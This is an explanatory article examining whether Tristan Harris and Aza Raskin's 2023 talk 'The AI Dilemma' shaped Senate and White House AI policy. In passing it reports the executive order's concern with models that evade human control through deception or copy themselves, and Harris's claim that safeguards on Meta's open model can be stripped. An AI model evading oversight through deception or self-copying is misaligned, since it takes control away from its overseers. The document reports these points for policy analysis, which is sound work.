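# Did "The AI Dilemma" talk shape Washington's AI policy?

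## What was "The AI Dilemma", and what is claimed about its influence?

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk about the risks of artificial intelligence that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave to invited audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco in early 2023, and then released as a podcast and a video. The two men co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that had until then focused on the harms of social media. They warned that AI companies were racing to release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to the public before anyone knew what the models could do. The talk has since gained a reputation for moving the Biden White House and the Senate to act on AI. Critics have attacked it as fear-driven lobbying.

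### Where the talk came from

Before "The AI Dilemma", Harris had written a slide deck that spread quickly inside Google. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he recalled joining the Gmail team after Google bought his start-up, Apture, and hearing an engineer casually suggest that phones should buzz for every new email. In 2013 he wrote more than 130 slides on how technology companies were fracturing people's attention and sent them to about 50 friends at Google. By the end of the next day, he said, some 500 people had the deck open at once, and he stayed on as a "design ethicist". He later became the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Raskin came to AI through the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication and on which he had worked since 2017.

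Neither man was known for warning about advanced AI. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris told the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) that in about 2015 he had gone to a conference of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He said he left frustrated that people there worried about a hypothetical runaway AI and ignored the one he saw in social media. By his account, he changed his mind in January 2023, when friends who now worked at AI labs called him. They told him that a large jump in capabilities was coming, that the government was not ready and that competition between the companies was out of control. He asked why the many people already working on AI safety and governance were not dealing with this, and his own answer was that their policy papers were not turning into action.

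Harris told another podcaster, Chris Williamson, that same month that the callers had asked him to use his connections in Washington so that people there would hear about it, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He and Raskin then interviewed the people he calls the top 100 in AI and turned the results into a presentation.

This is a participant's recollection from three years later, and Harris has not named the callers in these accounts. The talk supports the outline, though. In it, he compared his situation to getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, asking for help from outside the Manhattan Project, and said Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people in the industry. The figure of 100 interviews is a little less certain, because in 2023 he spoke only of dozens upon dozens of phone calls.

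### What Harris and Raskin argued

CHT recorded the San Francisco version of the talk, and The Singju Post published a transcript. Its argument rests on three "rules of technology": a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

Harris and Raskin used social media as their example. Harris called it humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a feed such as TikTok's runs on software that predicts which video will keep a person scrolling. He said the companies didn't set out to cause addiction, polarisation or the spread of false news, but their competition for attention did so. By the time the public noticed, politics, journalism and children's friendships all depended on the platforms, which made the platforms very hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin called this "entanglement",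 and they wanted rules for the next wave of AI before it became entangled too.

That next wave was the "second contact", with AI that creates material instead of only selecting it. Raskin traced the change to the transformer, a 2017 model design that lets researchers treat almost anything as language. A model learns by predicting the missing piece of a sentence, and the same method works on patches of an image, snippets of sound, brain scans or DNA. Fields that had once used separate textbooks could therefore share their advances, and progress sped up in all of them. He and Harris gave examples of software that could reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan, locate people in a room from Wi-Fi signals, or imitate a voice from a three-second sample. They nicknamed such systems "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, because the models developed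 abilities that their makers had not planned. They said one of these was research-grade chemistry, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut made a similar claim in a tweet later that month.

Language also mattered to the argument because laws, religions, contracts and friendships all depend on it, so a machine that can produce persuasive language can, on this view, interfere with any of them. Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that from then on the side with more computing power would win.

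Harris and Raskin described a race among companies to deploy AI. Harris said that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was building its chatbot into the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had just added one to its app, which was popular with teenagers. Raskin showed the friendly advice Snapchat's chatbot gave him when he posed as a 13-year-old girl about to go away with a man 18 years older.

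The talk refers to nuclear weapons throughout, both to convey the scale of AI's impact and to offer hope. Raskin quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one, and added that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, do not make stronger versions of themselves. More hopefully, Harris pointed out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that governments agreed to test bans. He likened the public release of AI models to testing bombs above ground, but conceded that AI would be much harder to contain because it needs no uranium.

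He and Raskin also played a clip from the televised debate that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they said 100 million Americans watched. The film seems to be Tristan Harris's model of how a presentation can change policy. In his interview with Sam Harris, he said that President Reagan was depressed for weeks after seeing it, and that the White House later wrote to the director that the film had helped make the Reykjavik summit with Gorbachev possible.

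The pair's proposals were narrower than their imagery suggested. They wanted companies to selectively slow the public deployment of large language models while research continued, and they wanted developers to be required to show that a system was safe before releasing it. Raskin mentioned identity checks for anyone who gets access to a model and legal liability for developers whose models leak and cause harm. The pair answered the objection that a slowdown would give China the lead by arguing that reckless deployment weakens a democracy from within, and that Chinese developers learn from models that American companies release.

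They opened with a survey statistic on how many AI researchers fear human extinction, and returned to it near the end, but Raskin told the audience that a takeover by smarter-than-human AI, though a real concern, was not their subject. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a hostile account, describes the talk as a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity, which fits the opening but not most of the hour.

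### From private rooms to YouTube

The dates are unclear because the talk existed in several versions and CHT's accounts are inconsistent. On its page about the talk's impact, CHT says industry insiders first made contact in the spring of 2023. Harris's January date fits the rest of the record better, since the interviews and private showings had to come before a recording made in early March.

CHT dates that recording to March 9, 2023. According to the description of the video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the talk took place at a private gathering of leading technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. Raskin's remark in the talk that Facebook had released its language model 13 days earlier confirms the date, since the company had announced that model, LLaMA, on February 24. OpenAI released GPT-4, the model the callers had been describing, five days after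 the recording.

A Washington audience had seen the presentation by then, or by the following day at the latest. The Center for Humane Technology's dated list of coverage, *Press & Media*, includes a March 10 article from The Information with a headline about "the Washington crowd" getting "an alarming crash course in AI", and Wired's critical piece, "How to Start an AI Panic", from the same day.

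CHT later released the talk to the public as a podcast episode on March 24. In the notes to that episode, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), it wrote that it had already presented the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in the three cities. CHT released the video on April 5, with a note beneath it urging viewers to call their political representatives and ask for hearings on AI risk, so from April the talk could also have reached Congress through constituents. Harris and Raskin kept giving the talk, including in May at Summit At Sea, a gathering for entrepreneurs.

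An official who attended an earlier showing in Washington did not see exactly the talk that is now on YouTube. Raskin complained on stage that they had to update the slides every day, and he had taken the Snapchat screenshots earlier that same day.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim about influence is that the talk shaped two of the main federal responses to AI in 2023.

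One is President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that the order required more than one hundred actions of federal agencies in its first year, on subjects including safety and security, privacy, civil rights and competition. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The other is the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted between September and December 2023. The meetings covered a wide range of subjects, and the last two dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

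The weak form is that the talk raised concern about AI among officials, whatever they then did about it. Evidence for this is often wrongly presented as evidence for the strong form. An official can be alarmed by a lecture without contributing to an executive order, and those who did contribute to one may have been alarmed already. There were many reasons for alarm in the spring of 2023, including ChatGPT's sudden popularity, GPT-4, and an open letter in late March in which more than a thousand signatories asked AI labs to pause for six months.

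Harris and CHT have both said things close to the weak claim. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris said that the audiences for the private showings had included national security people, contacts from the White House and the National Security Council, and the media. He gave no names, and the transcript is automatic, with garbled punctuation, so it is weak evidence of exactly who attended which showing. He went on to say that, as a result, CHT turned its whole attention to AI.

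The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) gives its fullest account of the talk's influence on its impact page, *The AI Dilemma*. CHT reports 3.6 million views and writes that the talk "informed policy discussions at the highest levels, including briefings to governors and their offices." It also takes credit for bringing the idea of an "AI race" into mainstream conversation, which is hard to accept because politicians and journalists were using the phrase years earlier.

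Governors had no role in drafting Biden's order or convening the Senate's forums. CHT does not name the governors it mentions, but its press list includes two articles from September 2023 about an executive order on AI by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. That order is separate from Biden's, so a claim that the talk influenced "an executive order" could refer to either one.

CHT mentions neither Biden's order nor the Insight Forums on its impact page, which ends with a request for donations. If CHT could document an effect on either, it would have good reason to include it there. The omission does not disprove the strong claim, since CHT may have preferred discretion about private meetings with federal officials. But the strong claim goes further than what CHT, the talk's own sponsor, wrote in its most promotional account. The view count is little help because it doesn't show whether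 any viewers worked in government.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence for either claim could show four different things. Suppose a chemist tours a state lecturing on lead in school drinking water, and a year later the state passes a rule on it. A sign-in sheet with the health commissioner's name would be evidence of *exposure*, meaning that an official saw or heard the talk. If the governor invited the chemist to a meeting, that would be *access*, even if the governor had never heard of the lecture. If the commissioner told a newspaper that the lecture had persuaded her to act, that would be an *attributed effect*. If the rule set the unusual limit that the chemist had proposed, and the drafting papers cited the chemist for it, that would be a *policy trace*.

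Any of these can exist without the others. Exposure shows that influence was possible. If a named official attributed an effect to the talk, that would nearly settle the weak claim. The strong claim needs a policy trace, or testimony from someone who helped write the policy.

Harris's account of his Washington audience is a speaker's own claim about whom the talk reached. Much of the rest of the public record concerns access to policymakers. Harris was among the technology figures who met Biden in San Francisco in June 2023, according to KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), and the Center for Humane Technology announced that he and Raskin had been invited to speak at the first Insight Forum. It is easy to read too much into this access, because they might have received the same invitations without the talk. Harris had been a well-known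 critic of technology companies since *The Social Dilemma*, and Wozniak, introducing the March 9 talk, said that the pair had already advised heads of state and members of Congress.

Even if the talk did influence policy, that influence would be hard to trace. Raskin presented identity checks and liability as solutions that other people had proposed to him, and Harris said the call for slower deployment came from AI safety experts they had telephoned. Those experts could speak to officials themselves, so a provision that matches something in the talk may have reached Washington through Harris and Raskin, or directly from the people they got it from.

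## Did the talk influence Congress?

The clearest evidence that the talk reached a member of Congress is a tweet by Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. He got some of the facts in it wrong.

### Murphy's chemistry tweet

On March 26, 2023, Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had decided to do so and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. He ended by warning, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

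The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation" who traced the claim to Harris and Raskin's presentation. The Washington Post also reported that Murphy had watched the video. If he did, he saw it before the public could, because CHT had released only the podcast by then. He may have had an advance copy or attended a private showing, or he may have only listened to the podcast.

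Murphy's wording also fits the talk. Raskin said that large language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry, and that people found this out only after ChatGPT had reached 100 million users. So "taught itself" came from the talk, as did the idea that nobody had planned it. Murphy added the claim that the product chose to study chemistry and then handed out the results, and he left out the company that, in Raskin's account, shipped it without knowing what it could do. The talk's nickname for these systems, "Gollems," made it easy to mistake a product for something that makes its own choices.

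Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that "every sentence is incorrect." In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she explained that there is no agent inside the chatbot to decide anything. The system builds a statistical model of the text in its training data, which included plenty of chemistry. This refutes Murphy's addition that ChatGPT decided to learn the subject, and it also counts against the claim that it "taught itself." Murphy was more accurate in writing that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn chemistry, because a model picks up such subjects as a by-product of learning to predict text, but its knowledge still came from the text it was given.

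Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI until 2022, worried more about where Murphy was getting his information. He told VentureBeat that the senator's tweet was "perpetuating fear-mongering" and that he saw an organised campaign behind such messages, though he did not know who was running it. He mentioned "a show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes." That sounds very much like Harris and Raskin's private showings, but he named nobody. He thought Murphy was sincere, but that talk of alien intelligence was distracting from automated systems already doing harm. He gave the example of Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

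Murphy objected to the corrections. In a reply that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced, he wrote that it was easy and fun to "terminology shame policymakers on tech" but that he was pretty sure he had the premise right. He now said the premise was that outsourcing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous and that the country was not having a proper conversation about it. In further tweets that Mitchell quoted, he said that he had been using shorthand, that he was not talking about AI "going rogue and destroying humanity," and that his critics wanted to bully policymakers out of regulating. Mitchell wished she had been more polite, but she found the last charge strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that he did.

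This is about the best evidence of an effect on Congress attributed to the talk, but it is limited because the attribution comes from an anonymous source and the effect was a tweet.

### What Murphy has argued since

Murphy has since become one of the more outspoken senators on AI, mostly about jobs. In June 2025 he published an essay arguing that it is a "fraud" to say regulation would make America lose its race with China (Axios, 2025). He thinks AI companies make the argument because they want to profit. In the same essay, he described a "race to deploy" what he called "job-killing AGI" before competitors could (Perrigo, 2025, in *TIME100 AI 2025*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.

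The phrase "race to deploy" could have come from Harris and Raskin, who also argued that fear of China was a bad reason not to slow down. But two years had passed, and by then many people were describing AI as a race. Murphy worried most about unemployment, which was not the talk's main concern. Perrigo mentions that Murphy had spent time with executives at the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, but does not mention the talk.

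Murphy has since worked on narrower questions. He and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a bill to reverse President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Murphy's office. At a hearing on AI in schools, Murphy asked whether experts should have to approve an AI product before a teacher can use it, according to a transcript from his office. The idea resembles the talk's call for proof of safety before release, but Murphy compared it to licensing teachers and to the approval required for other complicated technologies. He does not seem to have publicly credited the talk for any of this.

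### When Schumer began

Murphy did not convene the AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer did, so the strong claim about Congress depends largely on what moved Schumer.

Schumer was interested in AI well before 2023. In 2019 he told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the United States needed to invest heavily in the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer leads legislative effort to regulate AI*. He announced his plan to regulate it in mid-April 2023, about a month after Harris and Raskin's first documented showing in Washington. Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, says he had been discussing and circulating a framework "for months now," but a source told Axios that it had circulated only "in recent weeks" (*Scoop*, 2023).

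Schumer probably started before the Washington showing if "months" is right, and at about the same time if "weeks" is right. The dates don't rule out the talk as an influence, but they give no reason to suspect it either, because ChatGPT had already been public for more than four months.

Schumer cited China and the speed of the AI industry as his reasons for the framework. He called the draft AI rules that the Chinese government had released that week a wake-up call. The part of his framework closest to the talk would have required companies to let independent experts test an AI system before its release, and to give users the results. This was milder than what Harris and Raskin wanted, since a company could publish a bad result and release the system anyway. The other requirements covered who trained a system, where its data came from and how it arrived at its answers, which were not the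 talk's main concerns.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* gives the fullest account of how the group formed, and attributes it to alarm over ChatGPT. Schumer's three partners were already interested in AI. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat trained as an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had co-sponsored an AI bill in 2017 and had worked with Schumer on the 2022 law subsidising American chip factories. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had followed military AI for years, and AI-informed treatment had extended his late wife's life by about five months. All three had agreed to join before Altman testified to the Senate on May 16, and the four first met as a group the next day.

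Neither Harris nor the talk appears in that account. Rounds even said the group's summer briefings were meant to make senators comfortable with AI, so that "it's not a boogeyman."

Schumer announced the forums on June 21 in a speech at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The transcript (CSIS, 2023) contains ideas that were also in the talk. He said that companies might not adopt guardrails if their competitors did not have to, and that AI could discredit elections as early as the following year. He also listed "doom-day scenarios" among the subjects for the forums. But many people were making these points by June, and he made them as part of a framework whose "North Star" was innovation, whereas Harris and Raskin had asked for slower deployment.

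Schumer also said he developed the framework after months of talks with more than a hundred developers, executives, scientists, advocates and others. According to Gulf News, they included Microsoft president Brad Smith, Elon Musk and unnamed critics of AI. Harris or Raskin could have been one of those critics, but even if both were, they would have been only two of the more than a hundred people Schumer consulted.

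By the end of March, Harris had also met Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Warner's spokesperson (Axios, 2023). She said that Warner had also met Altman and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and that the subjects had included possible regulation and national security. This is solid evidence that Harris had access to Warner, but the spokesperson did not say that Warner had seen the talk or that Harris had changed his mind about anything. When Warner later arranged his own AI briefing for senators, the guests named in Gulf News came from Microsoft, a Georgetown University research centre and the White House.

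The talk competed with many others for lawmakers' attention and may have been only a small part of what they heard about AI. Altman had met at least 100 of them by early July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), and 123 companies, universities and trade associations had spent $94 million in the first quarter of the year on lobbying that covered AI and other subjects.

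Grisales (2023), in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*, quoted Schumer as saying that he felt "an obligation to get involved" because much worse things could happen if Congress did nothing. He added that the country had suffered when Congress failed to address other major changes in society. Harris had made nearly the same argument, using social media as his example, but Schumer had watched Congress fail to regulate social media and would probably have known this without Harris.

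### The first forum

Harris and Raskin both attended the meeting on September 13, 2023. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's published list of participants has 31 names for that day, including Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Union leaders, civil rights leaders and a few researchers also attended. Early reports of the guest list mentioned no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, which drew criticism.

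The Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Portland Press Herald, that the meeting lasted six hours, mostly behind closed doors. Schumer said that more than two-thirds of the Senate came. He asked the questions in the morning, and Rounds did so in the afternoon. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts complained that individual senators could not ask questions during the morning session. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, every guest raised a hand.

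In Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, Harris called that show of hands "unprecedented" and repeated the talk's case almost unchanged: companies were in a "race to release," the race would end in tragedy, and software could now copy a voice from three seconds of audio. He conceded that the group had not discussed specific regulatory agencies. The show of hands meant less than he suggested, because the guests could agree that government had a role while wanting very different things from it. Zuckerberg (2023) also agreed in his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards."

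The session was closed, so there is no public transcript of what Harris and Raskin told the senators. The Center for Humane Technology wrote in the notes to its podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) that the two had criticised Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. According to the Portland Press Herald, Harris argued that users could strip the safeguards from Meta's openly released model and get dangerous information from it, and Zuckerberg replied that the information was already on the internet.

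Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in facial recognition, told the Post that she had tried to counter the idea that the danger lies in AI working too well for its makers to control. She wanted senators to think about systems that fail now, especially when the errors affect people who are poorly represented in the data. She pointed out that doing well on the medical school entrance exam did not make GPT-4 fit to answer patients' questions.

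Senators heard Harris and Raskin make the talk's argument, and heard a rebuttal of part of it, in the same meeting. Schumer had announced the forums three months earlier, so while the invitation shows that his office thought the two worth hearing, it can't show that they were the reason he held the meetings.

Nobody from CHT is on the participant lists for the other eight forums. Venkatasubramanian, who had objected to the show-and-tell, spoke at the second. For the eighth, on long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios," the senators invited people who had worked on the subject directly, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with human extinction. Tech Policy Press reported that Schumer opened by asking each guest for a "p(doom)," the probability they gave to catastrophe from AGI. The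 question startled some of the guests. It is much closer to Russell's and Bengio's concerns than to the talk, which had set the takeover scenario aside.

### The roadmap and the bills

The four senators' roadmap of May 2024 is the best place to look for evidence that the talk influenced policy, because it sets out what they took from the forums. CHT appears only in the 31-page document's list of participants, and the senators do not cite the talk.

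Some of their recommendations do overlap with what Harris and Raskin wanted:

| What Harris and Raskin wanted | What the roadmap recommends |
|---|---|
| Developers must show that a system is safe before release | Companies should test systems and hold back any that fail industry standards; committees should work out when to require evaluation before deployment |
| Legal liability for developers whose models leak and cause harm | Committees should consider whether developers, deployers or users need new or clearer liability rules |
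| Limits on openly released models | Committees should study the differences between closed and open-source releases |
| Identity checks for access to models | No counterpart |
| Slower public deployment | No counterpart |

The overlaps are all on subjects that many other people had raised. Participants at the fourth forum asked for testing before deployment, the sixth forum was about liability, and guests at the second discussed open-source models without Harris or Raskin present. The roadmap's proposals are also much weaker than the talk's on each point, since they are mostly requests for committees to consider a rule. Its most concrete request is for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, a figure from the national security commission that Schumer had addressed in 2019. A call to spend more so that America stays ahead is hard to reconcile with the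 talk's call for companies to slow down.

The bills from this period reflect the talk's ideas even less. Around the time of the second forum, the four hosts introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which would pay people to find flaws in AI systems and order reports on AI in finance and the military, according to Tech Policy Press. Schatz and John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced a bill to label AI-generated content. Another bill that the roadmap endorses would give researchers shared computing resources, but it predates the forums.

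In July 2023 Schumer predicted a broad package of AI legislation within months, but Congress had not passed one when its term ended in January 2025. By then he had lost his majority, and the industry's attitude was changing too. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman and Smith, who both attended the first forum, urged senators in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach to AI.

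## Did the talk influence the White House?

President Biden could act on AI without Congress, and his executive order of October 2023 went much further than anything the Senate produced that year. Tristan Harris met Biden four months before he signed it and discussed specific proposals with people in his administration. It is much harder to show that these conversations changed the order, because many other people were advising Biden, and some of them have a better documented claim to have influenced it.

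### Harris's access

On June 20, 2023, Biden met eight technology experts from universities and advocacy groups at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. According to press reports in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), the guests included Harris, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley chemist Jennifer Doudna and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also attended.

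Harris described the meeting two days later in an NPR interview that KALW carried. He said he had focused on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden because he expected AI to make the false information already on social media much worse. When the host asked whether the message had got through, he answered, "Absolutely." But he said the group had not focused on specific regulatory proposals, which he had discussed in other conversations with people in the administration and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He gave legal liability as an example of an idea that could move ahead, since companies would release their models more slowly if they had to pay for the harm those models caused.

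So Harris had access to the president and the White House's science office. He didn't name the officials he had talked to or say that any of them had seen "The AI Dilemma". The NPR host, Mary Louise Kelly, had seen a talk he gave in March and asked him about its statistic on human extinction.

The June meeting came too late to have started the White House's work on AI. The chief of staff's office was already meeting several times a week about AI, and CNN reported that officials were preparing executive orders. Earlier showings of the talk could have contributed, and Harris has said that people from the White House and the National Security Council attended some of them. Biden seems to have taken the June meeting seriously. In the Associated Press account that Fortune carried, he told the advocates at the Fairmont, "This is important. Take as long as you need." But Harris was one of eight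 guests, and they had very different concerns.

Harris may well have briefed officials privately too, even if no press report mentions it. The visitor logs that the Biden White House published might reveal further meetings. They would show who entered the building but not what anyone watched there, and they would not cover phone calls or showings elsewhere in Washington.

Three days after Biden signed the order, Harris and Raskin discussed it on CHT's podcast with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In the notes to the episode, *A First Step Toward AI Regulation with Tom Wheeler* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), CHT called the order "sweeping" and said it addressed many of the risks of AI. CHT did not claim to have had any part in the order, either in the notes or on its page about the talk's impact.

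### What alarmed Biden

Biden's science adviser showed him what AI could do at about the time Harris and Raskin were touring with their slides. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, writes that Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 for the demonstration. Levy attributes both the demonstration and the later order to the shock of ChatGPT. Prabhakar had already been teaching other top officials about AI. She has a doctorate in applied physics and had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so she probably didn't need Harris and Raskin to explain language models to her.

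The date of Prabhakar's demonstration is a little uncertain. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites a White House official who said Biden had an AI lesson in April, in which he watched ChatGPT at work and saw fake images of himself and his dog, Commander, as well as deepfake videos of himself. This could be the same session or a second one. Even if Levy's date is right, Prabhakar's demonstration could have come before or after the talk's Washington showing, which took place by March 10.

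Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Reed cited fake images, bad AI poetry and voice cloning, which he said could turn three seconds of someone's voice into an entire fake conversation. The threat of fake images and sounds led Biden to make labelling AI-generated material a priority, and he also worried about older people getting scam calls in a relative's voice. Raskin had used the same three-second figure on stage, so the talk may have been the White House's source, but it was not the only possible one. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers had described a system that could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, and anyone preparing a briefing on AI that spring could have come across it.

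Biden also shared Harris's main argument, that the government had waited too long to deal with social media and should not repeat the mistake. Before his closed meeting with Harris and the others began, Biden told reporters at the Fairmont that social media had shown the harm a powerful technology can do without safeguards. Harris had made that case for years, so he may have helped form Biden's view through *The Social Dilemma* and his other work, well before his AI talk. The view was also common by then, and CNBC reported that many people in Washington wanted to avoid another failure to regulate early.

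The Associated Press also reported that Biden watched the Tom Cruise film *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David one weekend. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Hagy and Jones (2023) treated the film as a cause, writing in Fortune, in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, that it had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. They also reported that the order was months in the making and that Biden had been alarmed before he saw the film, which came out on July 12.

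The film shows why claims about the talk's influence need caution. A named official who watched it with Biden said it gave the president more to worry about. That is very good evidence that Biden saw the film and some evidence that it affected his mood, but it is no evidence that the order would have been different without it.

### Others who could claim credit

The order's clearest predecessor is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out principles for protecting people from unsafe or discriminatory automated systems. The White House published it in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and five months before CHT recorded the talk. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden named the blueprint among the steps his administration would build on, along with an AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and his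 own February 2023 order on racial equity. These are policy traces in the strict sense because the order cites them.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had complained about the "show-and-tell" in Washington and San Francisco, helped to write the principles while working for Biden. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to make the order deal with harms that AI was already causing, and some of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union, met officials. The order's passages on discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare grew out of this work and took little from Harris and Raskin's talk.

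Several people claimed a share of the credit when Biden signed the executive order. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, said the order included many of the principles it had called for since April. In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023), the two Democratic members of Congress thanked the administration for "heeding our call" to include principles from the blueprint. Both were asking the White House to follow its own blueprint, so it is hard to know whether their requests made any difference. It would be just as hard to establish the talk's influence by pointing to similar ideas in the order.

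Barack Obama has a stronger claim to influence, because a senior official credited him by name. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, who oversaw the work on AI, told ABC News that Obama's advice had been "critical" to the administration's strategy. According to Landers and Barr, Obama discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June, met industry leaders and Schumer, and consulted academics and advocates on the administration's behalf. His own White House had published a report on AI in 2016. Zients was responding to a story about Obama and had good reason to be generous, but he also had direct knowledge of the work. He also credited experts "from civil society to tech innovators to scientists," a description that could include Tristan Harris along with hundreds of others.

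Press reports have also credited the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government, with a role in the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan had been his colleague at a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny founded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had paid for almost all of the centre's work, and the foundation's main donor was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such arrangements let funders influence policy from inside the government. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to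 Biden and senior White House staff.

The administration was employing specialists in AI and national security two years before the talk. They are a more likely source than the talk for the order's technical provisions on dangerous models. However, this evidence does not show that RAND wrote any part of the order, and Matheny had left the White House more than a year before Biden signed it.

### The order and the talk compared

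Harris and Raskin wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it. Biden's order partly met this goal. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies developing them had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for the tests.

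The government would know more about the risks, but the order did not require companies to prove a model was safe before releasing it. A company that reported bad results could still release its model.

In the talk, Raskin had also mentioned identity checks for people who get access to AI models. The order has similar checks, but for people renting computers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers. American cloud companies would also have to report foreigners who rented computing power to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. These checks extended an order on foreign hackers that President Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, more than two years before the talk.

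Biden's executive order created no new liability for developers whose models leak. He said only that using AI does not excuse organisations from their existing legal obligations. He also did not ask companies to slow down. He cited the speed of AI development as a reason for the United States to lead, and promised to attract more of the world's AI talent to the country.

The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception, and it required companies to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. The talk had mostly set these risks aside, but AI safety researchers had been writing about them for years and are a more obvious source for these provisions.

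Even a close match on testing would not prove that the talk influenced the order. The 2022 blueprint had already called for testing before deployment, and the order built on voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House earlier in 2023. Harris and Raskin's proposals also came from other experts. Connecting a provision to the talk would require an account from someone who worked on the order, or a detail so unusual that it almost certainly came from the talk.

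### California's order

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom used wording close to the first of Harris and Raskin's three rules of technology, which is that a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities. Newsom signed his own executive order on AI on September 6, 2023, and explained it in an interview published by The Japan Times (2023). He said that generative AI "is a new technology and requires a new class of responsibility."

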